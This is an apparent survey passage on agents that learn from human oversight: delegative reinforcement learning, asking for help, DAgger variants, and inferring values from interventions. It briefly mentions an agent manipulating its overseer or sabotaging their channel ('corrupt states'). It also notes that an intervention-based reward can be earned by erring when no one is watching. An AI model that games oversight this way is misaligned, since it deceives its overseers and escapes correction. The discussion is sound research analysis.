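The theorem covers a noisily rational human whose reliability $\beta$ is high enough. Kosoy scales values so that, over a horizon of $t$ steps, falling into a trap loses about 1 and wasting a single step loses about $1/t$. On this scale, $\beta$ must grow faster than $t^{2/3}$.

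Suppose there is also a third button, a dud that gives no reward but does no harm, and the horizon is a billion steps, so $t^{2/3}$ is a million. If $\beta$ is also a million, the human is $e^{1{,}000{,}000}$ times less likely to press the trap than the best button, but only 0.1% less likely to press the dud. A human acting alone would waste almost half the steps on the dud. After about 16 million delegations, less than 2% of the total steps, the human's presses would typically favor the best button over the dud by two standard errors. The agent could then press the best button for the remaining steps.

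Kosoy's bound on total regret over $n$ steps is of order $n^{2/3}$. Both the human's and the agent's policies have to suit the horizon. If the chance of ending up in a trap were the same for every horizon, expected regret would grow in proportion to the horizon.

The method is a form of IRL, but its bound is on regret and holds even if the agent doesn't identify the reward function. In the same way, an agent could copy the turn into the lane without learning why the driver took it.

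Kosoy calls the assumption about the human "unrealistically strong". The same $\beta$ has to make the human almost indifferent to a wasted step and practically infallible about traps. The human can be uncertain about the world, but then the agent does only as well as the human's beliefs allow.

The theorem also allows for "corrupt states", in which the human's choices are no longer a reliable guide, for example because the agent has manipulated the human or someone has sabotaged the channel between them. But the theorem applies only if the human avoids these states as if the agent would behave in the worst possible way afterwards.

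### A merely sane advisor

Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017) weakened the assumption by letting the agent see the rewards. In each state, the human now only has to avoid actions that destroy long-run value and take a nearly optimal action with at least some fixed probability. The regret bound rises to order $n^{3/4}$, and the proof covers only worlds with finitely many states.

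The agent needs to see the rewards because a sane human's choices may reveal very little. If there are no traps, somebody who picks actions at random counts as sane, and the agent could watch that person forever without learning which actions are better. In this version the agent learns what is safe from the human's choices and what is good from the rewards. Its hypotheses all share one reward function, so it has nothing to learn about the human's values.

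Kosoy's 2019 algorithm divides time into blocks. At the start of each block, the agent draws a hypothesis about the world and the human from its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It discards any hypothesis whose probability falls too low. Before each action, it checks whether the human might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent takes the action, which must be safe because a sane human never enters a trap. Otherwise, it delegates the action to the human.

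For a horizon of a million steps, the bound on regret is of order 32,000 and the bound on the number of delegations is of order 32, leaving out constants, which can be large. Both bounds grow roughly with the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2, so going from ten hypotheses to a thousand multiplies them by about a thousand.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent can rarely track the probability of every hypothesis in a complicated world. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) relies on similarity instead. It assumes that what the human did in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one, with the added risk at most proportional to the distance between the two. The agent's goal is to avoid catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, nearly as well as the human would.

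Similarity isn't enough by itself. Suppose situations lie along a line divided into 10,000 short sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent predict which is safe in another. An agent that asks only a hundred times has to guess in almost all of the sections, and half its guesses are wrong. In Plaut and colleagues' construction, each wrong action has only about a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe. But over a million steps, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about 4 in a million, while the human would avoid it for certain. They prove that for any agent whose requests shrink toward zero as a share of all steps, there are worlds like this, where catastrophe becomes almost certain as the number of steps grows.

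The agent can do far better if the human's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. A standard learning algorithm then predicts what the human would do, and occasionally asks for help at random to improve its predictions. Before acting on a prediction, the agent looks for the most similar situation in which it asked for help and the human chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks for help. For instance, a treatment that a doctor chose for a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably also safe for a 3.1 mm spot.

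The learning algorithm rarely makes mistakes, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. As the horizon grows, the added risk of catastrophe over the whole run goes to zero, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks for a takeover.

Avoiding catastrophe isn't the same as doing well, since a cart that never moves is safe too. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to total reward. They compare the agent with a human who starts from the same place, so an agent that falls into a trap the human would have avoided incurs regret at every later step. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, both the regret and the number of requests over $T$ steps are, up to logarithms, of order

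$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

For a million steps and $n = 1$, that is about 32,000 requests. For $n = 10$ it is about 530,000, or more than one every two steps, because the agent has to cover a ten-dimensional space with examples. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded demonstrations could reduce the number of requests considerably.

This agent never sees a reward, and its behavior doesn't depend on the reward function. The regret bound therefore holds simultaneously for every reward function with values between 0 and 1, including ones that conflict with the human's values. The agent ends up behaving much like the human, so it scores nearly as well as the human under any of these functions, but it learns nothing about which one represents the human's values.

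### What the human has to know

These schemes assume a competent human, which is open to objection. Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes applications should have someone available who almost always acts safely, and that if no such person exists, it may be better to avoid the application. Their bounds also compare the agent with the human, so even if the human is fallible, the agent is hardly more dangerous than the human would be alone.

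Taking over on request is in one way easier than supervising, because the human doesn't need to spot the agent's mistakes. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may fail to recognise a course of action that leads to disaster, even if they would never take it themselves.

But the human may have to take over in unfamiliar situations. Kosoy's definition requires the human to be sane in every state, including states that only the agent would have got into. A careful driver who never speeds may not know how to handle a car that is already skidding. Cohen and colleagues' imitator is less likely to cause this problem because it stays close to the human's habits.

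The definition also excludes cases where people want the agent's help because they can't avoid a disaster themselves. Kosoy acknowledged this and called the requirement "still unrealistic for humans in the real world". According to *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Kosoy later developed a variant in which the agent can deal with catastrophes that the human couldn't handle alone.

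A competent human who waits to be asked can't correct an agent that is wrong but doesn't ask. If none of the imitator's models is right, the leading ones may agree on the wrong action. Cohen and colleagues admit that a computational model will never match a real person exactly. Plaut and colleagues assume that their agent measures the distance between situations perfectly, which is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody knows how to build one. A human who checked every step might catch the resulting errors.

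## DAgger and expert labels on the learner's own path

In DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, the agent acts, and in every state it reaches, the human says what they would have done there, without waiting for a request. DAgger researchers call the human the expert and the agent the learner, and in many of their experiments the expert is a program. The method addresses a weakness of behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to copy recorded demonstrations.

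### How small errors compound

After its first mistake, a cloning learner may be somewhere the expert never went, where its predictions may be no better than guesses. Suppose a task lasts 100 steps, and the learner has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake at each step on the expert's path but gets every step wrong after its first mistake. It would make about 4.9 mistakes per run on average, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes.

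Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general bound. Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert with probability $\epsilon$ on the expert's own states, and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps, the learner's total loss is at most $T^2\epsilon$ more than the expert's. In some problems the extra loss does grow with the square of $T$.

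The problem appeared in Super Tux Kart, a racing game. A person steered a kart around a track that floats in space, and the learner, a linear function of the pixels in a shrunken screenshot, tried to copy the steering. More laps of human driving didn't stop the learner from falling off the track. The laps were all much alike and didn't show how to recover from a bad position.

### The algorithm line by line

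DAgger gets those missing examples by letting the learner drive:

1. Start with an empty dataset and any policy for the learner.
2. In round $i$, run the task with shared control. At each step the expert acts with probability $\beta_i$, and otherwise the learner does.
3. Have the expert label every state visited in that round with the action they would take there, whoever was in control.
4. Add these labelled states to the ones from all earlier rounds.
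5. Train a new policy on the whole dataset, and go back to line 2.
6. After the last round, keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

Line 2 hands over control at random, with an agent share of $1-\beta_i$. Line 3 distinguishes DAgger, because the human provides a choice even at steps the agent controls.

The mixing weight $\beta_i$ usually starts at 1, so the first round consists of ordinary demonstrations. After that it can shrink gradually or drop straight to 0. The theory requires only that its average over all rounds approach 0. The expert's share has to shrink because the learner will eventually act alone, and even a little help can change which states it reaches. If the expert acts at 1% of steps, it still acts at least once in 63% of 100-step runs.

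Some help from the expert in the early rounds can still be useful. Ross and colleagues also trained a learner to play Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. Early policies often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, which filled the dataset with near-identical states. When $\beta_i$ halved every round, the final policy travelled 3,030 of about 4,250 units per stage, compared with 2,980 when the expert stopped acting after the first round. When $\beta_i$ fell by only 10% per round, the learner was still improving after 20 rounds.

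How much DAgger helps in theory depends on whether the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, one of the learner's policies costs at most

$$u\,T\,\epsilon_N$$

more than the expert, plus a constant. Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any single policy could have achieved on the states from all $N$ rounds. With $T = 100$, an error rate of 0.001 and $u = 2$, this term is 0.2, while the bound for cloning is 10. On a wide road, $u$ is small because the expert can steer back to the middle. On a cliff edge it can be as large as $T$, and then the bound is no better than the one for cloning.

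In the kart game, DAgger's learner stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. An earlier method, which ended up choosing at random among its past policies, still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

DAgger also collects more labels, which might explain some of its success. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) separates the effect of having more labels from the effect of where they are collected, using a robot that retrieves objects from clutter. Cloning succeeded 66.7% of the time with 26,373 labels and 78.8% with 111,555. DAgger reached 90.7% with the same larger number. So about half of the total improvement came from having more labels, and about half from labeling the states the learner visited. A single round of DAgger, with about half as many labels, reached 87.1%.

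### Asking for fewer labels

Labelling every state is tedious, and letting a bad policy act can be dangerous. Several variants therefore give the expert control only in some states. *TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. SafeDAgger trains a second model to predict when the learner's action would differ from the expert's by more than a set amount, and the expert acts whenever the model predicts such a difference. LazyDAgger uses two thresholds to prevent rapid switching. The expert takes over when predicted uncertainty rises above the higher threshold and keeps control until it falls below the lower one.

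TubeDAgger decides who has control from the learner's current state, regardless of the action the learner is about to take. Before training, it computes a "tube" around the states that the expert is likely to visit at each moment. The learner keeps control while it is well inside the tube, even if it acts differently from the expert. In simulated locomotion tasks, this led to fewer switches than LazyDAgger. But if the tube is too narrow, the expert does nearly everything and the method turns into behaviour cloning, and if it is too wide, training can stop while the learner still performs poorly.

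Another variant, ThriftyDAgger, requests help when a state is unfamiliar or risky. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a statistical calibration method to judge whether a state is new, and requests no label if the dataset already covers similar states.

Switching control at every step also makes the system oscillate, so human experts struggle to give useful corrections, as Wang and Kantor (2026) point out in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*. Many robotics teams instead let the person decide when to take over. Wang and Kantor's method does this in principle, but for reproducibility their experiments use a planning program as the expert.

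### Counted per trajectory, interaction need not help

For more than a decade, the $T^2$ bound was the main theoretical argument for DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a better analysis of cloning removes much of DAgger's theoretical advantage. Their learner minimises the logarithmic loss, the sum of $\log(1/p)$ over the demonstrations, where $p$ is the probability the learner gave to the expert's action. A policy that gives the expert's action zero probability even once has infinite loss.

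Suppose the expert is deterministic, the learner chooses from a finite list $\Pi$ of policies that includes the expert's, and the total reward of a run lies between 0 and $R$. After $n$ demonstrations, with probability at least $1-\delta$, cloning has a regret of at most

$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Regret here is how much less reward the learner earns than the expert. With $R = 1$, a million policies and $\delta = 0.05$, about 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand.

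Compounding error doesn't ruin this because the learner and the expert visit the same states until they first disagree. If the learner would disagree somewhere in a fraction $p$ of the expert's runs, it also leaves the expert's path in a fraction $p$ of its own. Each departure reduces the run's total reward by at most $R$. A deterministic policy with that $p$ has a $(1-p)^n$ chance of matching all $n$ demonstrations, so a policy that does match them probably has a small $p$, however long the runs are.

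The older analysis combined two worst cases that can't occur together. If the learner's errors are spread over many runs, the demonstrations soon expose them. If the errors are concentrated in rare runs, they can go unnoticed, but the learner rarely leaves the demonstrated path.

For DAgger, the corresponding bound is of order

$$\frac{\mu H\,\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $\mu$ is the most reward a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards (the counterpart of $u$). If every step can earn up to 1 point, $R$ can be as large as $H$, and DAgger's bound is better only when $\mu$ is well below 1.

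Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can do better in general. For any number of runs $n$, there is a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method, interactive or not, has a regret of at least order $H/n$, even though $\mu = 1$. For example, suppose a cart starts in a basement once in every $n$ runs on average, and stays there for the whole run. One of two buttons earns a point at each step, and only the expert knows which. The learner has a fair chance of never seeing the basement in $n$ runs, and then has to guess which button to press. Letting the learner drive the cart doesn't help, because no action leads to the basement.

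Interaction can still help in particular cases. If the learner needs a separate policy for every step, with nothing shared between them, DAgger can replace $R$ with $\mu$ in the bound. If the expert's opening move is very complicated but easy to correct for later, an interactive learner can learn the correction instead of the move. Some problems also have a "revealing" state that the expert never visits, where a single label identifies the expert's policy among the candidates. An interactive learner that deliberately goes there needs only a few runs. DAgger doesn't explore deliberately, so in Foster and colleagues' example it does no better than the general lower bound.

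The learner's list of policies must also contain the expert's policy, or something close to it. A linear function of a few hundred pixels surely can't reproduce everything a person does when steering a kart, so the kart result doesn't contradict the theorem. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) found that DAgger brought meaningful gains mainly when the expert had full information about the problem, and only marginal gains with two less informed experts.

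Interaction has a much larger advantage over cloning when the expert sometimes slips. In the model of Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, the expert does the right thing with probability $1-\eta$ at each step and otherwise picks an action from a noise distribution. The learner tries to match what the expert would achieve without slips. An expert who slips at one step in ten completes a 100-step task without a slip about once in 38,000 attempts, so recordings rarely show the later steps of a slip-free run. They prove that the number of demonstrations cloning needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For an interactive learner that knows how the noise works, the number of runs needed grows at most with the square of the number of steps. This learner acts on its own best guess during the run, so a wrong label spoils one data point but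 doesn't affect the rest of the run.

### Counted per label, it can

Foster and colleagues count runs, but a DAgger run of 1,000 steps requires 1,000 labels, many of them for nearly identical states. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labels instead. Their version of DAgger, called Stagger, lets the learner complete a run, picks one state from it at random, asks the expert for a label there, and updates the policy before the next run. After $N$ labels, with $B$ candidate policies, its regret is at most

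$$\mu H\,\frac{\log B + 2\log(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

To compare this with cloning, let $C$ be the cost of one interactive label relative to one recorded step of an ordinary demonstration. The money for $N$ labels would buy $CN/H$ demonstrations, and Foster and colleagues' result then bounds cloning's regret by a quantity of order

$$\frac{R H\,\log B}{C N}.$$

Stagger has the better guarantee if $C$ is well below $R/\mu$. Suppose a run can earn up to 1,000 points and a single wrong action loses at most 50. An interactive label is then worth paying for if it costs less than about 20 times as much as a recorded step. With 1,000 steps per run, a million candidate policies and 100,000 labels, Stagger's bound is about 7 points, leaving out constants and the $\delta$ term. For the same budget, cloning's bound is about 138 points at $C = 1$, 28 at $C = 5$ and 7 at $C = 20$. The omitted constants could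 move the break-even point, so $C$ should be well below 20.

The basement example, where $R = H$ and $\mu = 1$, shows why both theorems can be true. A hundred thousand recorded steps make up only 100 runs of 1,000 steps. If the expert instead labels one step per run, the same number of labels covers 100,000 runs, which are far more likely to include the basement. The learner, rather than the expert, drives between labels. Li and Zhang don't count that driving, which is reasonable in a simulator but less so for a real car.

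The experiments tested Stagger on four simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics engine: Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, and a trained neural network served as the expert. With half as many labels as cloning, Stagger matched or beat it on several of the tasks. The gains were smaller on Ant and Hopper, which are easier. The theory covers discrete actions, but the robots' actions are continuous, so these results support the general idea but don't test the bound.

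Li and Zhang also show that combining recordings with labels can work better than using either alone. Suppose the expert drives along a cliff edge and is occasionally pushed onto a safe slope, from which it returns directly to the edge. A wrong move on the edge is fatal, while a wrong move on the slope leads to a rest area. The expert never visits the rest area, so a cloned policy has no examples of how to leave it. A learner that relies on interaction keeps falling off the cliff before it can learn much else. A learner that first trains on recordings of the edge and then drives reaches the rest area without falling, and needs just one label there. On the four robots, with $C = 2$ and a suitable share of the budget spent on recordings, this hybrid did better than either method alone.

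### Language models as learner and expert

Compounding error also affects language models that work as agents. An agent that fixes software bugs may take dozens of turns, and every turn becomes part of the input for the next. *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a student model's histories drift from those of the expert model it was trained to imitate. The gap narrowed slightly until about turn 10, widened sharply until turn 30 and kept growing after that.

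To fix this, they let the student start on a bug, then switch to the expert at a random turn between 0 and 30 for the rest of the run. They keep only the runs whose final code passes all the tests, discard runs with repetitive loops, and train the student only on the expert's turns.

The larger student had 32 billion parameters, and its expert was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Before this training, the student solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Training on another 3,000 runs done entirely by the expert raised its score to 36.0%, while training on 2,000 such runs and 961 with a switch raised it to 40.0%. When the training also included the student's own turns, the score was only 31.8%.

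In a smaller comparison, switching later seemed to help a little, but the difference could easily be chance. Students scored 31.0% after training on switches in turns 0 to 6 and 32.6% after training on switches in turns 16 to 30, a difference of about eight tasks out of 500. Lauffer and colleagues note that their method doesn't inherit DAgger's guarantee. The expert keeps control after the switch, so the expert's choices again determine most of the states in the training data.

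*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original DAgger. A random draw at each turn determines whether the student or the teacher acts, and the teacher acts less often as training goes on. The teacher labels every turn, whoever acts. The paper compares this method with four alternatives, using students with 4 and 8 billion parameters and a 30-billion-parameter teacher. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

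| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, with a reward for passing tests | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's own runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation (the student acts throughout and the teacher scores its output) | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

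The reinforcement learning runs used a much smaller set of tasks, so their low scores are weak evidence about that method. The comparison with on-policy distillation is fairer. Early in training, a weak student acting alone goes off course, and the teacher can only comment on situations the student is unlikely to recover from. After about 3,000 training samples, the 4B student that shared turns with the teacher solved 20% of a 100-task subset, compared with 13% for the student that always acted alone. The Mario-playing agent had the same problem when it got stuck against an obstacle, and the remedy was also to let the expert act some of the time.

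In both studies the expert is another model, which can label thousands of states without getting tired or bored. These scores therefore show that labels on the learner's own path are useful, but not that a person could supply them with a reasonable amount of effort.

### What the labels reveal about the expert's values

The expert's labels teach the learner how to act, but they are also evidence about what the expert wants. Ross and colleagues suggested that the retraining step could infer a cost function and plan with it, instead of copying actions. Li and Zhang list as a limitation that their learner aims only to match the expert, which a learner can do without a reward function.

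If the expert is optimal, the label $a^*$ in state $s$ means that

$$Q(s,a^*) \ge Q(s,a) \quad\text{for every other action } a.$$

With four actions, each newly labelled state adds three inequalities that the reward function must satisfy, one for each action the expert didn't choose. Together, the inequalities from all the states are equivalent to Ng and Russell's condition for the expert's policy to be optimal. Passive observation gives inequalities only for the states the expert reaches, so labels for other states can further narrow the set of feasible reward functions.

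Under a chance handover, the person steering the cart chose between the garden and the car park on at most one trip in eight, because the agent had to have control at the first fork and the person at the second. DAgger removes this conflict. If the learner drives the whole way and takes the detour half the time, half of all trips produce a label at the second fork. But the person has to pay attention and answer at every step.

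A label in an unfamiliar state can also show how much something matters. Suppose the person loses $c$ points if the vase breaks. An ordinary label in front of the vase reveals nothing about the size of $c$. But if the learner skids and the cart can miss the vase only by hitting a lamp worth 15 points, the label shows whether $c$ is above or below 15. If every value from 0 to 40 was equally likely beforehand, the label gives 0.95 bits of information that a person who never skids would not have provided.

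DAgger visits whatever states the current policy leads to, without seeking out informative ones. As the policy improves, these become the same states the expert's policy would reach. Once the learner stops skidding, it gets no more labels about lamps and vases, so DAgger tends to reveal most about values in the early rounds, while the learner is still bad. SafeDAgger and TubeDAgger restrict the range of states further by keeping the learner close to the expert's behaviour or path. To infer the reward function, a learner would do better to seek out informative states, as in Foster and colleagues' example with the revealing state.

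Even if a learner chose its states perfectly, labels could reveal only the expert's full solo policy, because each label is what the expert would do in that state if they stayed in control. Two reward functions that lead to the same solo policy therefore produce the same labels everywhere. The sea-lover and the lane-lover, whose rewards differ only by potential shaping, would both label the main road with a turn into the lane. If the expert is noisily rational, DAgger, like any other way of covering more states, can only reveal sooner what watching the expert would eventually reveal.

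This ceiling depends on the expert answering as if they were driving alone. Lauffer and colleagues' expert keeps control after the switch, but in DAgger the learner may well take the next step. Suppose a person at the first fork knows that the learner will be driving when the cart reaches the vase, and that the learner breaks the vase half the time. If they take that into account, they will recommend the corridor only if $c$ is below 4, so their answer gives information about the vase that a solo label wouldn't. But if they recommend the detour, a learner that treats the answer as a solo label will conclude that they prefer the detour, and will keep taking it even after learning to steer past the vase.

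## What interventions, and their absence, say about preferences

DAgger requires a person to give the action they would take at every step, but the person never feels the effect of that action because the learner keeps driving. In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), the person can take over at any time and hands back control when satisfied. The agent retrains on the actions the person took while in control and discards the steps it took on its own.

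Those discarded steps are evidence too, because the person could have taken over at any of them and didn't. When the person takes over is also informative, apart from what they do next. But to infer someone's values from either, the agent needs to know how that person decides when to step in.

### How much silence is worth

Suppose a cart starts to cut across a lawn. The agent has two equally likely candidates for its owner's reward function. Under one of them crossing the lawn is bad, and under the other it is fine. An attentive owner takes over with probability 0.8 if it is bad and 0.05 if it is fine. If the owner does nothing, Bayes' rule gives

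$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{silence}) = \frac{0.5\times0.2}{0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.95}\approx 0.17.$$

A takeover would have raised the probability to 0.94.

If the owner looks only half the time, takeovers become half as likely under both reward functions, so a takeover is as informative as before. Silence is less informative because the owner may have been looking elsewhere, so it lowers the probability only to 0.38. On average, one crossing now gives 0.18 bits of information instead of 0.48.

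How much the agent can learn from repeatedly crossing the lawn without a takeover depends on how the owner's attention lapses. The table gives the probability that crossing is bad, given several crossings without a takeover.

| Silent crossings | Owner always watches | Owner watches each crossing with probability 1/2 | Owner watches all crossings or none, with probability 1/2 each |
|---|---|---|---|
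| 1 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 20 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.42 |

In the last column, the probability starts to rise again after the third crossing. Even an owner who doesn't mind would occasionally raise a false alarm, so after 20 crossings without an intervention, the most likely explanation is that nobody is watching.

### Letting the agent go on as a choice

Reward-rational choice is a single formalism that covers interventions and many other kinds of feedback. It treats whatever the person does as a choice from a set of options, links each option to its outcome, and assumes that the person picks better options exponentially more often. A demonstration is a choice among all possible paths, a comparison is a choice between two of them, and not intervening is a choice to let the agent continue.

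For takeovers, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, give a formula that differs only in the shape of the noise. Let $a_h$ be the action the person would take in state $s$, and $\hat\pi$ the person's beliefs about what the agent is going to do. Under a candidate reward function $R$, the person expects to gain

$$\Delta_R(s) = Q_R(s,a_h) - \sum_a \hat\pi(a\mid s)\,Q_R(s,a)$$

by acting instead of the agent. The person takes over with probability

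$$P(\text{takeover}\mid s,R) = \Phi\big(\Delta_R(s) - \kappa\big),$$

where $\kappa$ is the effort of taking over and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The formula contains the person's beliefs about the agent because a robot can't check every action with a person in advance, so the person has to decide before seeing what it does. To update on a takeover, the agent multiplies the probability of $R$ by this number and by the probability of the correcting action under $R$. To update on a silent step, it multiplies by one minus this number.

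Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot that moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the person expects the robot to knock the jar off with probability 0.3, that taking over requires 1 point of effort, and that the robot doesn't know whether the person values the jar at 10 points or at 1. The person would take over with probability 0.98 if they value the jar at 10 points and 0.24 if they value it at 1. If the robot initially considers both values equally likely and the person doesn't take over, the probability that they value the jar at 10 points falls to 0.03.

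That conclusion is far too strong if the person trusts the robot more than the agent assumes. Someone who expects an accident with probability 0.1 would take over only half the time for a 10-point jar, so if they don't take over, the agent should not lower the probability below 0.38. Korkmaz and Bıyık list as a limitation that their method assumes people predict the robot accurately.

### What the timing can add to watching

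An optimal person's takeovers can reveal how much they value something, which their own driving never would. The vase in the corridor, for example, is worth anything from 0 to 40 points, and the agent breaks it half the time. If taking over takes 5 points of effort, the person does so only if the vase is worth more than 10. Seeing whether they take over gives 0.81 bits of information about the vase's value on average, while watching them drive past it every day gives none. The effort provides a scale for measuring that value, much like the tolerance in repeated IRL.

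Korkmaz and Bıyık use the fact that, for a noisily rational person, the difference in $Q$ between two actions equals the difference in the logarithms of their probabilities. They can therefore compute the chance of a takeover from the person's policy, without a reward function. This makes training easier, but it also means that an agent that already knew the person's full policy, the person's beliefs about the agent and the effort $\kappa$ could predict every takeover rate, so it would learn nothing more about the reward from takeovers. As with a chance handover, the benefit of observing takeovers by noisily rational people is that the agent needs less data.

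### Silence as approval

The simplest use of silence is to treat it as approval. In Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, the person has a region of "good enough" behaviour in mind, stays out while the agent is inside it, and takes over as soon as it leaves. In the lawn example, this replaces 0.8 with 1 and 0.05 with 0. The learner then fits a score to every state and action, with low scores for good ones:

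- Steps well before a takeover must score below a fixed threshold.
- The last steps before a takeover must score above it.
- Where the person acted, their action must score lower than every alternative.

HG-DAgger relies on the last of these constraints alone, and Spencer and colleagues show how that can fail. Suppose the learner can turn left or right at a junction. Left leads somewhere bad, where the person always takes over and turns left again. The dataset contains only that second turn, so a policy that turns left both times fits it perfectly, even though the person has to take over on every run.

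They tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that had to learn a tight right turn from a human supervisor. They labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad, because the car plans 15 steps ahead. The car needed 311 steps of human control before it stopped hitting things, compared with 223 for HG-DAgger, so learning from the steps without intervention didn't make it safe sooner, but it did make the driving smoother. HG-DAgger's car wove from side to side because its dataset consisted largely of abrupt rescues, and its final steering was about 60% jerkier. A car trained on 24 full demonstrations never learned to avoid collisions.

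The learned score separates acceptable behaviour from unacceptable behaviour, but differences in score within either group needn't mean anything. It isn't a reward function, and it needn't be the sum of future rewards under one. Spencer and colleagues accept this because their aim is a car that people don't have to correct. In their simulations, when an expert judged similar-looking situations very differently, the learner's performance levelled off below what the expert's labels for every state would have allowed.

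### Turning takeovers into a policy

Korkmaz and Bıyık also use the steps where the person does not intervene, but treat them as limited evidence. Their program trains one network to imitate the person and another to represent what the person expects the robot to do, adjusting both until the formula for when the person takes over fits the record. Only the first network is used after training, so the method produces a policy.

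After four rounds of three attempts each, a real robot arm trained this way pushed an eight-sided block through a matching hole 80% of the time, while methods that imitated or reweighted the recorded actions barely improved. In a study with ten people, the formula predicted takeovers better than a separately trained neural network or a rule that always predicted no takeover. The simulated comparisons are less convincing, because the simulated people followed the same formula the method assumes.

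Showing the person what the agent is about to do can also make their expectations more accurate. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) draw the path that a simulated car would follow over the next second if it kept doing the same thing. If the person takes over, the program records a preference for the person's action over the car's, both now and in the next few states on the predicted path. It adds these preferences to its training data and adjusts the policy to make the preferred action more likely and the rejected one less likely.

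The person never expresses a view about those later states, so the assumed preferences can be wrong. For example, a swerve that avoids a truck now may hit a wall half a second later. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the person's. The bound includes a trade-off, because looking further ahead covers more of the states that the car will visit but makes more of the assumed preferences wrong. In their tests, looking four steps ahead worked best.

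With a real person supervising, the car reached its destination in 76% of test runs after 10,000 training steps, of which the person controlled 2,900. The best competing method reached 46% with 4,900 steps of human control, and expert intervention learning reached 1% with 6,900. When a program acted as the expert, the full method reached 81%, compared with 42% when it only imitated the expert's actions and 4% when it used only the preferences. So the preferences helped a lot, but only when combined with imitation. The method, called preference learning, produces a policy, which can't be used to work out what the person would want on different roads.

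*RLIF* (2023) constructs a reward from takeovers by penalising the agent when the expert steps in. This lets the agent outperform a mediocre expert, because it doesn't have to copy the expert's actions. But the reward measures how well the agent avoids interruption, so an agent could earn it either by driving well or by making its mistakes when the person isn't watching.

### Turning takeovers into values

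Two studies use the same recordings to try to infer what each person wanted. The recordings show 120 people supervising a robot arm that put blocks into holes, which they could grab at any time. They believed the arm was learning from them, but it followed preset paths, some of which led to the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, estimate where the person wanted the block to go. They train a model to predict when people step in for each possible goal, then use Bayes' rule to infer the goal from when the person actually stepped in. This is a small case of reward inference, in which the unknown part of the reward is a location. For corrections in the first 90% of the arm's path, combining the timing with the position and direction of the person's first push gave a better estimate than using the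 timing or the push alone. Including later corrections reversed this result, because people then grabbed the arm so close to the goal that its position was enough. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go, because the arm's position was again enough.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, use 876 of these corrections to learn how good the person considers each situation. Each correction yields two sets of comparisons. For the period before the takeover, they treat every moment as slightly better than the next, because they assume people step in after things have been getting worse. For the period after it, they treat the corrected path as better than the path the robot had planned, comparing the two at 30 matching points. They assume only that the correction was better than the robot's plan, not that it was the best possible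 one.

The comparisons from after the takeover were particularly good for finding the goal. Those from before it were better for predicting the time left until a takeover, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the comparisons from after it. Keeping both sets of values worked well for both purposes, including for people whose corrections the program had never seen. Keeping both also worked significantly better for finding the goal than a version of MILE adapted to learn values.

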